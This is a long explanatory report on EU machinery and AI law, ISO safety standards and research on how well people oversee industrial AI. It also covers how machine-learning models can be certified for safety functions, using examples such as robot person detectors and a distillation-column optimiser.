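European Union machinery law lets manufacturers rely on human attention only after they have taken other measures. Under Annex III of *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which contains the essential health and safety requirements, they must first eliminate hazards or minimise risks through design, then add protective measures such as guards, and only then warn users about the remaining risks and specify any training needed. Under section 1.6.4, they must also limit the need for operators to intervene and make any unavoidable intervention easy and safe.

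For AI, this means that the machine must stay within safe limits whether or not anyone is watching. Section 1.2.1 says that control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. If a learning robot finds a quicker path that swings its arm over a walkway, the controller has to block the movement.

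People must also be able to correct such a machine at all times to maintain its inherent safety. The regulation doesn't define "correct". A stop button alone is arguably not enough, since a robot that behaves dangerously will do so again after a restart. The manufacturer probably has to provide a way to change the robot's behaviour, such as restoring an earlier version of the model or imposing a lower speed.

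Overseers' power over the machine has limits, however. The control system must prevent changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, whether the machine or an operator makes them. Stop controls have priority over start controls, and after any stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. A supervisor can therefore always make the robot safer, but must not be able to override a stop, even one that looks like a false alarm.

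Article 14(4)(d) makes no such distinction. It refers to overriding a system's output in general, which includes the person detector's stop command. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" allows the Commission to address this when it writes Article 14's requirements into the Machinery Regulation. A sensible rule would let people override a command to move but not a command to stop.

### Attention and information

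Section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, requires manufacturers to reduce fatigue and stress as far as possible. One of the principles they must take into account is "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A robot maker could hardly defend a design in which someone has to watch a video feed for eight hours to catch the detector's mistakes. The principle limits how far manufacturers can rely on continuous monitoring, one of the categories in the draft oversight standard. A person can reasonably watch a machine during a ten-minute trial, but an alert is usually better for normal production.

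Machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy must also, where relevant, communicate to operators in an understandable way what they are about to do and why. An automated cart could project its route onto the floor, and a robot cell could display that it has slowed down because somebody is standing at the north entrance. A distillation column may fall outside the Machinery Regulation, but a display showing what the model would do next and why would also have helped the operators at Yokkaichi tell a clever adjustment from a fault.

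Section 1.7.1.1 requires the information needed to control a machine to be unambiguous, easy to understand and limited enough not to overload the operator. If a fault in an unsupervised machine could endanger people, the machine must give a suitable sound or light signal. Operators must be able to check at any time that their warning devices work, which is useful for a system that may go months without giving a warning.

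### Why the emergency stop is a backup

The Machinery Regulation requires a normal stop control that brings the whole machine safely to rest and then cuts the energy supply to its actuators (the motors and other parts that move it). Each workstation must have a control that stops some or all of the machine's functions, depending on the hazards there. If production needs the power to stay on, for example so that a robot can hold a part in position, the regulation allows an operational stop, which halts the machine without cutting the power, but the control system must monitor the standstill.

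Most machines also need an emergency stop, typically a red button. It must be easy to see, quick to reach and work in every operating mode. Once pressed, the stop command must stay in place until someone deliberately releases the button, and releasing it must only permit a restart, not cause one. When several machines work together, the stop controls must also be able to stop related equipment whose continued operation could be dangerous, such as a conveyor that would keep pushing parts into a stopped robot.

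Section 1.2.4.3 describes emergency stop devices as "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". A manufacturer therefore cannot use a supervisor's emergency stop button to justify leaving out the person detector or installing an unreliable one.

ISO 13855, the international standard on positioning safeguards, provides a way to calculate how far a safeguard must be from the hazard. The 2010 edition expresses the minimum distance as

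S = K × T + C

K is the speed at which a person approaches (1,600 mm per second for someone walking), T is the time from detection until the dangerous movement has stopped, and C is an allowance for how far part of the body can get past the sensor before it reacts. The 2024 edition divides that allowance differently, but the distance a person covers while the machine is stopping still depends on speed and time.

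If the detector and the robot together need 0.5 seconds to stop, a person walking at 1,600 mm/s covers 1,600 × 0.5 = 800 mm in that time. The safeguard must therefore detect people at least 0.8 m plus C from the hazard. If the stop depends on a supervisor who needs another 1.5 seconds to notice the person, decide and press the button, the person walks a further 1,600 × 1.5 = 2,400 mm. The required distance rises to 3.2 m plus C, four times as much before C is added.

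Under the 2010 edition, C is 850 mm, roughly the reach of an arm, for a light barrier with widely spaced beams. With that allowance, a cell designed for the automatic stop needs 1.65 m between the barrier and the hazard. Someone who crosses the barrier and keeps walking would reach the hazard in about one second, but a supervisor's stop would take effect only after two.

The same calculation applies to delays within the AI. If the model must detect a person in five consecutive images before it reacts, and the camera takes 20 images a second, confirmation takes about a quarter of a second, which adds 0.4 m to the distance. The engineer can reduce the delay by requiring fewer images, but the robot will probably stop more often for shadows and passing carts.

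A larger cell would not make the supervisor a good safeguard, because the formula assumes that detection succeeds. A light barrier reacts whenever something breaks the beam, but a supervisor may be looking elsewhere. The emergency stop is still worth having because it can stop a robot that is throwing parts or has already trapped somebody, and it lets people respond to problems the designers did not foresee.

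### Robot cells under ISO 10218:2025

ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, applies the same reasoning to robot cells. It is voluntary and has two parts, one for robot manufacturers and one for integrators.

The standard separates emergency stops, which people trigger by hand, from protective stops, which safeguards can trigger automatically. The person detector provides a protective stop, and the integrator has to calculate the detector's position or range from how fast a person approaches and how long the machine takes to stop. Afterwards, someone normally resets the safeguard from outside the protected area, where they can see that nobody is still inside. The Machinery Regulation does allow a machine in automatic mode to restart without intervention if this creates no hazard, but that exception is hard to use if a worker could be kneeling behind a pallet,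 out of the camera's view.

People have much more direct control when they work inside the cell, for example to teach the robot a new path. In manual mode at reduced speed, the robot may move at no more than 250 mm per second, and only while the operator holds a three-position switch, called an enabling device, in its middle position. Letting go stops the robot, and so does squeezing the switch hard, as people may do when startled. This works because the robot moves slowly and the operator doesn't have to decide to press anything to stop it.

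The 2025 edition also includes rules for people and robots sharing a space, which ISO previously published separately. One method is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows down or stops to keep a safe distance from people. The calculation of that distance must include the robot's own movement. For example, if a robot moves towards a person at 1 m per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes evenly for another 0.4 seconds, it travels 0.3 m before it stops. The person covers 0.8 m in that time, so they need at least 1.1 m between them, plus allowances for reach and measurement error.

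At 0.25 m per second, with the same braking force, the robot would stop in 0.2 seconds, and the distance would fall to about 0.36 m plus allowances. Slowing down early therefore lets the robot keep working while someone is fairly close, which is what the Fraunhofer prototype aims to do. A human supervisor could not adjust the speed that often or that precisely.

### Supervisors of driverless vehicles

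The Machinery Regulation's most explicit rules on human supervisors concern autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless forklifts. The regulation defines this as mobile machinery that performs all its essential safety functions in its travel and working area without permanent interaction with an operator. Such machinery must operate in an enclosed, protected zone or have devices that detect people and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment requires it.

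Where relevant, the vehicle must have a "supervisory function", which the European Union defines as remote, non-permanent surveillance through a device that receives information or alerts and gives limited orders. The supervisor can stop the vehicle, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state, but cannot take over the driving. The device must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the vehicle's operation and movement, and alert them to dangerous situations that require intervention. The vehicle must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

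The supervisor is a human on the loop with a restricted role. They can do other work between alerts, and the vehicle must carry out its safety functions even while it follows a remote order. If a supervisor presses "start" when someone is standing in front of the forks, the vehicle must not move.

One badly drafted sentence in these rules allows the supervisor to act remotely only when they can see the vehicle's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and when the protective devices are operational. This makes sense for starting a forklift, but the remote actions also include stopping it. Read literally, the sentence would bar a supervisor whose camera fails from stopping the vehicle remotely. Lawmakers almost certainly did not intend this, and the general rules provide some protection by requiring that a lost connection not create a hazard. A manufacturer can avoid the problem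 by making the vehicle stop automatically when the supervisor loses the picture.

### Approval or the power to intervene

What people must be able to see, override and stop in each example system depends on how soon its output takes effect and whether anyone can undo the result.

| System | Approval before action | Power to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Person detector | Not for stops, because approval would come too late | People must be able to stop the robot, and normally a person resets it after a protective stop |
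| Inspection model | Neither law requires it | Neither law requires it for the model, although the station needs its usual stop controls |
| Optimiser | Neither law requires it for each setting | If the system is high-risk, operators must be able to reject its settings and stop it in a safe state |
| Task assigner | The AI Act does not require it for each job | If the system is high-risk, supervisors must be able to disregard, override or reverse its decisions |

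The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A task assigner's decision to send someone to another packing station for an hour will rarely have such effects, but a dismissal would. A factory should therefore have a manager make any decision about dismissal, with enough time and information to disagree with the software.

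A factory has the most choice in how it oversees the optimiser. Operators can review valve settings before they take effect, so it is sensible to start with a trial period in which they approve the settings, as at Yokkaichi. Once the plant has evidence that the model works and that independent interlocks will contain its errors, operators probably only need to be able to intervene. If nothing else would catch a dangerous valve setting in time, the provider should keep the approval step or, better, add an interlock.

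A factory that wants to exceed the legal minimum for the inspection model should have people review passed parts as well as rejected ones. For brake components, an inspector should examine the parts that the model passed with low confidence and a random sample of the other passed parts before they leave the plant.

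## Do people who oversee industrial AI catch its errors?

People catch many of an industrial AI's errors but rarely all, and they sometimes overrule it when it is right. In the two experiments closest to factory work, people checking circuit boards caught between 66% and 97% of the AI's mistakes. In simulations of process control, up to 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. There is little industrial evidence, and most of it predates 2025, because the newest experiments tend to study office work such as grading and fact-checking. There is even less evidence on people who supervise moving robots.

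### Inspecting circuit boards

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes the most realistic experiment, which took place in a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in 2021. 48 workers were asked to approve or reject 200 images of circuit boards, of which 28 were defective. An AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong. Some saw only the score, while others also saw a heatmap of where the AI had detected possible faults.

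Workers who saw only the score overruled 86.4% of the AI's wrong results, but also 6.5% of its correct ones. The published rates imply that the AI made about five errors in 200 boards, so the average worker corrected about four errors and introduced about 13 new ones.

| | Defective boards passed (of 28) | Good boards rejected (of 172) |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 2 | 3 |
| Workers who saw only the score | About 5 | About 8 |
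| Workers who also saw the heatmap | About 2 | About 1 |

Adding a person who saw only the score more than doubled the number of defective boards that passed inspection. Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the AI's errors and did slightly better than the AI alone, but only because they rejected fewer good boards; they passed about as many defective ones. Every worker had AI support, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done without it.

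In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for 96 defects. Half of them worked without help. The others believed that a robot had checked the boards first, and saw its marks on all but five of the defects. Those five came in the last quarter of the session, after the robot had seemed to make no mistakes for over an hour.

People checking after the robot found 3.3 of the five defects on average, against 4.2 for people working alone. Both groups searched as much of each image and spent as long on it, and those checking after the robot said they felt responsible for the result. The researchers suspect that they looked at the defects without really noticing them. The check was still worthwhile, because the robot's marks and the human check together covered about 94 of the 96 defects (98%), whereas people working alone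 found about 80%.

### Accepting wrong advice

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) separates several causes of automation bias using a simulated life-support system. When a part such as a valve breaks, an automated aid names the fault, and the operator can check the diagnosis against the readings. In two earlier studies of this kind, 21% and 75% of participants acted on a wrong diagnosis, most of them without checking it properly. Others in such experiments see the contradictory readings and discount them, or look at them without taking them in, as the students may have done with the circuit boards.

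Participants who had seen the aid fail during training were less likely to skip the check. Professional experience seems to protect only partly against following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

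In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos gave more than 1,300 teachers in Greece identical student work with a deliberately wrong grade, and told them that either a person or an AI had assigned it. The teachers were more likely to let an unfairly harsh grade stand if they thought it came from an AI, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from company reports, and corrected the AI less often when a correction took extra work.

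These are mostly errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* explains that overreliance also produces errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the automation gives no alert. In a factory, an inspector might miss a cracked part because the inspection model passed it.

The AI Act mentions automation bias but not the opposite mistake of overruling a correct output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that providers may therefore design systems that encourage people to overcorrect, and suggests that this may fit the law's aim of reducing risk. But it may not, since workers in the Siemens results who rejected the AI's correct warnings let defective boards through.

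### Losing vigilance

People find it hard to keep looking for something that almost never appears. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) sums up research on mammography and baggage screening with the phrase "if you don't find it often, you often don't find it". Looking for an AI's errors gets harder as the AI improves, because the errors become rarer.

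*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a version of this for paid work. In simplified form, suppose that checking a part costs an inspector effort worth c, the AI is wrong with probability p, and a careful check catches an error with probability q. If the factory pays a bonus B for each correct final result, checking raises the expected bonus by only B × p × q. The effort pays off for the inspector only if

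B ≥ c / (p × q)

If c is €0.10 and q is 0.8, the bonus must be at least €1.25 per part when the AI gets one part in ten wrong, and at least €125 when it gets one in a thousand wrong. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports similar work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who conclude that vigilance gets more expensive as AI gets more reliable. Most inspectors don't earn a bonus per part, and many take pride in their work, so they won't stop checking altogether. But a factory can't assume that they will stay as attentive after the AI improves.

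In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024), AI recommendations improved operators' performance in a simulated plant and reduced their mental workload. However, operators may become less aware of what the plant is doing as they come to depend on the recommendations. They can then perform well in ordinary conditions but struggle to notice when a recommendation makes no sense.

### Losing manual skill

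An overseer who stops an AI often has to do its job by hand. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, with 56 engineering students, participants had trouble returning to manual control after using the most automated aid, which carried out the whole repair once they confirmed it. In an earlier experiment, by contrast, participants whose aid acted unless they vetoed it spent longer checking its diagnoses and coped better when it failed completely, but differences in time pressure make that result hard to interpret.

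Neither experiment can show what happens over years. At Yokkaichi, anyone who joined after the optimiser took over may have had little practice at adjusting the valves by hand. A plant that relies on its staff to take over should schedule regular manual running, as it would fire drills. The evidence that skills fade in factories is weak, but regular practice would cause less disruption than finding out during a fault that staff can't take over.

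### What process plants learned from alarms

Human attention limited how well people could oversee process plants long before the plants used machine learning. In the 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994, the operators received 275 alarms. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, concludes that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. Their screens also gave no proper overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

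The industry responded with alarm management, which is designed around the limits of an operator's attention. The main standards, ISA-18.2 from the United States and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, are voluntary. They suggest an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes, with a manageable maximum of two. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as a flood, and the rate at Milford Haven was about 25 times that threshold. Floods should occur less than about 1% of the time.

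Alerts from an AI use up the same attention as alarms from equipment. If a plant installs five models that each alert the operator once an hour, a limit of six an hour leaves room for only one alarm from all the pumps and valves. Yet each supplier could truthfully say that its model rarely interrupts the operator. The factory therefore has to set the limit for the operator's position as a whole, and decide which existing alarms to remove before it adds a new model.

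### Which remedies work

**Explanations** help in some tasks. Heatmaps worked well at Siemens, but when Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions, the heatmaps didn't help them catch the AI's mistakes. The radiologists overruled 50.8% of wrong results with heatmaps and 57.7% without. Their overall accuracy rose with heatmaps because they followed correct results more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also found no significant difference, with participants overriding wrong advice 37.7% of the time with written explanations and 40.0% without. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples increased reliance on wrong advice.

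The difference is likely because a factory worker can check a heatmap at a glance. If it highlights a capacitor that looks fine, the AI is probably wrong. It is harder to resolve a shadow on an X-ray by looking again, or to check a task assigner's explanation that someone received a job because of past productivity. Explanations are most useful when they point to something the overseer can verify independently.

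**Confidence displays** affect how closely people check an AI's predictions. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. That saves time if confidence is a good guide to accuracy. After drift it may not be, because a model can be highly confident about a type of crack it has never seen.

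**Independent judgement** means that people decide before they see the AI's result. Many systems show the result first. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes one such system, used in Catalan prisons to predict reoffending, which offers staff one button to confirm its assessment and another to change it. Staff agree with the assessment 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of the system's warnings prove right (its positive predictive value).

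Two inspectors who each independently find 70% of defects will together find 91% (1 − 0.3²), but the gain shrinks if the second relaxes because of the first. Cymek tested this with pairs of people searching images for rare targets. Second inspectors who could see their partner's marks spent significantly less time searching. When the marks were hidden, there was no sign of reduced effort, but pairs raised more false alarms than people working alone. Pairs found more targets than single inspectors in both arrangements. Both partners were human, so the effect may differ with an AI. A factory that can't afford to have people inspect every part without seeing the AI's result could do so for a sample.

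**Seeded test defects** are known faults that managers slip into normal work. Airports do this by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of bags, which makes targets less rare and keeps screeners alert. Seeding also lets people experience an AI's failures, and in the life-support simulations that experience made them less likely to accept the AI's output without checking it. In a press shop, the seeded panels would have to include cracks that the model misses, because a crack the model catches doesn't test the inspector. Staff would also need a reliable way to remove the seeded panels before they reached a car.

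Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) also argues for testing people and algorithms together, when the algorithm performs well, moderately and badly. In the research it describes, brief training and a good algorithm were not enough.

**Workload limits** have the least direct evidence for AI, but the alarm standards provide a model. Cymek also cites research in which people noticed fewer of a machine's errors when they had several tasks at once, which is a reason to limit an overseer's other jobs as well as the number of alerts. For inspection, the limit could be a minimum time per part. The Siemens workers had about ten seconds per image and used about five.

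### From the laboratory to the shop floor

Laboratory results could overstate the problem. Many participants have no stake in the task, and some online workers try to finish as fast as possible. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, all four of which gave domain experts tasks that suited their work. The mammography experiment also had the supposed AI give wrong answers in 12 of 40 cases after building up participants' trust, and a factory would probably replace a model that was wrong so often.

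Other differences suggest that oversight in real factories is worse than in the experiments. At Siemens, 14% of the boards were defective, far more than on a well-run line, and the session lasted at most 35 minutes. An inspector six hours into a night shift, with one defect in a thousand parts, has a much harder job. People in experiments also know they are being watched. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

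The experiments are therefore more useful for choosing between designs than for predicting a catch rate. A heatmap will probably work better than a score alone on a similar inspection line, but using the 96.9% figure in a risk assessment would be a mistake.

### Does oversight just shift the blame?

Critics of mandatory oversight can argue that it protects companies more than it prevents errors. A supplier sells a model that sometimes fails, and a factory decides how many parts each inspector must check in an hour, but when a cracked part gets through, the record names the inspector who approved it. The students who checked after the robot missed a third of its errors, even though they took as much time as those working alone. The arrangement itself probably made them less attentive, though an investigator might blame carelessness. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human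 LLM Collaboration* (2026) cites earlier research that found oversight often becomes procedural rather than substantive.

Defenders of human oversight reply that it works when people have the time, information and authority to do it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds expertise, a suitable interface and a well-designed job to the list. There is fairly good evidence that information helps, at least in inspection, and evidence from alarm management supports the need for time. The evidence for authority comes mostly from practitioners' accounts. Brian Ashcraft, an engineer at the chemical company Dow, says in Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* that an operator who can't explain what an AI adviser is doing is "obligated to turn it off". Operators can do this only if managers accept the lost production.

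The defenders are probably right about an inspection desk, where the worker can see the fault and has time to reject the part. Their case is weaker for a control room, where an operator waits months for a rare failure, and it doesn't apply when the person detector misses someone, because there is no time to react. The critics' charge is fair if a factory has never measured what its overseers catch under a normal workload. Such a factory can't know whether the inspector had a realistic chance of finding the crack, so it has little basis for blaming them.

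## When may a machine-learning model perform a safety function?

No EU law bans machine-learning models from performing safety functions. A manufacturer may use one if it can show that the function will very rarely fail dangerously. However, the established ways of showing this suit relays and hand-written software better than learned models. The main solution is to surround the model with a conventional safety function, so that nobody's safety depends on the model alone. At least one company has gone further and announced a certificate, at the lowest of four integrity levels, for an AI camera that stops machines.

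### How engineers rate a safety function

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly. Unlike a fence, which physically blocks people, a light barrier protects them only if its sensor reacts, its controller passes on the signal and the robot's brakes work. Engineers therefore need to know how often any of these parts will fail.

IEC 61508, the basic international standard, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for electrical and programmable safety systems in any industry. *AI at work* (2021) explains that several more specific standards derive from it. Machine builders use IEC 62061, which also has SILs, or ISO 13849, which has five performance levels (PLs) from a to e. The process industry uses IEC 61511, for example for interlocks on a distillation column.

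For functions that have to work often, each level limits the average number of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves people unprotected. If a light barrier stops the robot for no reason, this interrupts production but people are still safe, so that failure doesn't count.

| Dangerous failures per hour | SIL | PL | Worst rate allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None | a | One in 10,000 hours (14 months) |
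| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | b | One in 100,000 hours (11 years) |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | c | One in 330,000 hours (38 years) |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | d | One in 1 million hours (114 years) |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | e | One in 10 million hours (1,140 years) |

SIL 4 is stricter still, but the machinery standards don't use it. Under ISO 13849, the required level depends on how badly the hazard could hurt someone, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could get out of the way. A large robot that could kill a worker who enters its cell several times an hour needs PL d, or PL e if the worker would have little chance of avoiding it.

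Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that the safety system of a robot designed to work without a fence reached PL d with 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, a typical figure equal to about one dangerous failure in 660 years of continuous running. Engineers normally calculate such figures from the known failure rates of the components and the share of faults that the system's self-tests detect.

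### Why learned models fit badly

That calculation works for random hardware failures, such as a relay that wears out. Systematic failures have a fixed cause in the design, so they recur under the same conditions, and only a change to the design or the way people work removes them. All software errors are systematic, so for ordinary software the standards prescribe methods for specifying, writing and testing the program instead of relying on a calculated failure rate. These methods get stricter at higher levels.

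A learned model's errors are systematic too, but they depend on the training data and the situation. Suppose the person detector misses people in 10% of images. If these errors were random, it would miss someone in five images in a row only once in 100,000 (0.1⁵). But if it misses a worker because they are crouching in orange overalls in front of an orange robot, it may well miss them in all five images, since the same cause is present in each.

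The main international document on this problem is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024). The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report cites research suggesting that random memory errors rarely disturb deep neural networks, so better hardware would not solve the main problem.

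The technical report also explains why the methods for ordinary software don't work well for learned models. Training data take the place of a written specification of the model's behaviour. For example, nobody writes down what a person looks like from above when half hidden by a pallet. Engineers also can't fix one weakness in isolation. If they add images of crouching people, the retrained model may get worse at recognising people who carry boxes, so they have to test everything again. Finally, testers can't match parts of a neural network to parts of the problem it solves, as they usually can with an ordinary program.

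*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the ExamAI project, concludes that the SIL approach of prescribing a set of measures for each level can hardly work for machine learning. It instead proposes assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. For the person detector, an assurance case might link the claim "the model recognises crouching people" to specific training images, test results and lighting limits. Assurance cases suit learned models better than a fixed list of methods does, but they leave more to the assessor's judgement.

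According to Fraunhofer IKS, the machinery standards require AI to meet the rules for conventional software but give little guidance on suitable methods or metrics. The institute developed its own person detector using a process from ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles.

### Proving reliability by counting failures

A manufacturer could instead ignore how the model works and count how often it fails. If dangerous failures occur at a constant average rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, the manufacturer needs a test so long that a detector with rate λ would have at most a 5% chance of passing it:

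e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

To show fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the threshold for PL d and SIL 2, the detector must run for about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. That is 342 years for a single unit, or 125 days for 1,000 units running day and night. A single dangerous failure during the test raises the required time to about 4.7 million hours. PL e requires ten times as many hours as PL d, which is almost three and a half years for 1,000 units if no dangerous failure occurs.

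125 days is optimistic, since an hour tests the detector only if somebody comes near the robot, so an empty night shift doesn't count. If people approach ten times an hour, one failure per million hours means one missed person in 10 million approaches, and the manufacturer needs about 30 million approaches without a miss. At ten approaches an hour, a model that detects 99.9% of approaching people would miss someone every 100 hours, which is 10,000 times too often.

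The result also applies only to conditions like those in the test. If all 1,000 units work in brightly lit warehouses, their record is weak evidence of how the model would perform in a dim foundry. The test also needs a way to detect failures that cause no accident. If the model misses a person while the robot is at the other end of its cell, the hour is recorded as failure-free unless a second sensor or a reviewer catches the miss. Until the test is over, something else must protect the people in those 1,000 workplaces. A supplier that then retrains the model can no longer rely fully on the old record.

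Counting failures can still contribute evidence. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) links failure-rate estimates and "proven in use" arguments, which rely on a record of earlier operation, to existing clauses in functional safety standards. TR 5469 recommends testing a person-detection model on a large database of images, sized according to the target failure rate and the required confidence. Testers can also include rare but dangerous situations more often than they occur in real life. This makes weaknesses easier to find, but testers must correct for the different mix before estimating a failure rate.

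### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 offers an example of how to classify AI by its role in a safety system, shown here with factory examples.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make decisions automatically | A person detector that stops the robot |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but does not make its decisions | A model that checks whether a safety camera's lens is dirty |
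| B1 | Used only in development, to create a function that can decide automatically | A tool that derives fixed stopping rules for a controller |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An optimiser that makes the interlocks act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it cannot affect it | An inspection model on its own computer |

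It also sorts the technology into three classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and check using existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but additional methods can reduce the risk sufficiently. For Class III, no known methods can do so. One product can contain components from several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

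A Class III model is therefore acceptable only at level D, which allows any class. The person detector is at level A1, so it must be Class I or II. The technical report doesn't specify exactly where Class II ends or which SIL a Class II model can reach, and two competent assessors could disagree about the same detector.

The scheme also assumes that AI at levels A1 to C learns only during development. Only a model at level D may keep learning in use. This is because testing shows how a model behaves when it is tested, and further learning gradually changes that behaviour.

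TR 5469 contains no requirements, but ISO and IEC are developing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 will set requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, Part 2 will give guidance. Part 3 will contain examples. A joint working group of the international committees for AI and for functional safety is developing the series, according to BSI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The finished series will be voluntary.

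### Putting a conventional safety function around the model

Since nobody can easily prove that a model is reliable enough, engineers try to design the machine so that nobody has to. They let the model work only within limits that a simpler system enforces. For the optimiser, this works as follows:

1. Engineers define a safe state, such as normal DCS control or a complete shutdown of the column.
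2. They set limits on quantities that ordinary sensors can measure, such as liquid level and pressure.
3. While the plant runs, a runtime monitor checks the model's inputs and each valve setting it proposes.
4. The controller passes on settings within the limits, and reduces or rejects the others.
5. If the process still approaches a limit, or the monitor itself fails, an independent safety function brings the column to its safe state, whatever the model's output.

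The limits must leave the interlock enough time to work. Suppose the column floods at a liquid level of 90%, the level can rise by at most 2 percentage points a minute, and the interlock takes 90 seconds to work. The level can rise by 3 points after the interlock reacts, so the interlock must react at 87% or lower. But TR 5469 warns that if engineers set the limits too tightly, the model can do little more than imitate the limiter, and the plant gains nothing from the AI.

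The person detector is harder to protect in this way. A level sensor can show that the optimiser has made a mistake, but only another device that detects people can show that the detector has missed someone. One solution is to add a laser scanner that stops the robot when anything enters the danger zone. The camera monitors the area further out and slows the robot early when it detects a person. If the model misses someone, the scanner still stops the robot in time, provided the scanner's zone is large enough for the robot to stop from full speed.

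This arrangement loses part of the AI's benefit, because the scanner also stops the robot for passing carts. An engineer might therefore let the camera cancel the scanner's stop when it recognises a cart. The model would then be part of the safety function again, since the robot would keep moving if the model mistook a person for a cart. A useful test of such a design is whether the AI can only add stops or can also cancel them.

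Engineers can also monitor the model itself. An input monitor flags images unlike the training data, such as those from a lens covered in steam, and an output monitor flags implausible results, such as a person who vanishes between two images. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes such a monitor for cars. It detects when the AI has failed without warning and triggers a safe state. The aim is to let engineers base their safety case on the monitor, even if they can't fully verify the model.

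That only works if the monitor catches nearly all of the failures. If the model above misses someone every 100 hours, a monitor that catches 99% of the misses would reduce the rate to one every 10,000 hours, which is barely PL a. To reach PL d, the monitor would have to catch 99.99%, and the manufacturer would also have to prove that figure. The model's confidence score is a poor basis for the monitor, because neural networks often give wrong outputs high confidence scores.

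A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two models that each miss one person in 1,000 would together miss one in a million if their errors were independent, but two models trained on the same images will probably miss many of the same people. TR 5469 suggests using different development teams, training data and types of sensor. Orange overalls may confuse a camera model but should make little difference to an ultrasonic sensor such as Sonair's ADAR One. That sensor received certification for SIL 2 and PL d in June 2026, according to New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety*.

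### Does a model that has stopped learning still "evolve"?

The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment for AI safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" but does not define that phrase. The full wording, quoted in IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, covers both safety components sold separately and systems built into a machine. Most models learn during training and then run with fixed parameters, so the reach of the requirement depends largely on whether these models count as self-evolving.

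Under the narrow reading, only a model that keeps learning in use is self-evolving. This fits the words more naturally, and some of the recitals support it. Recital 12 refers to machinery that "can learn to perform new actions", and Recital 55 excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving". A frozen detector would not count as self-evolving under this reading, since it normally gives the same answer to the same image for as long as it runs.

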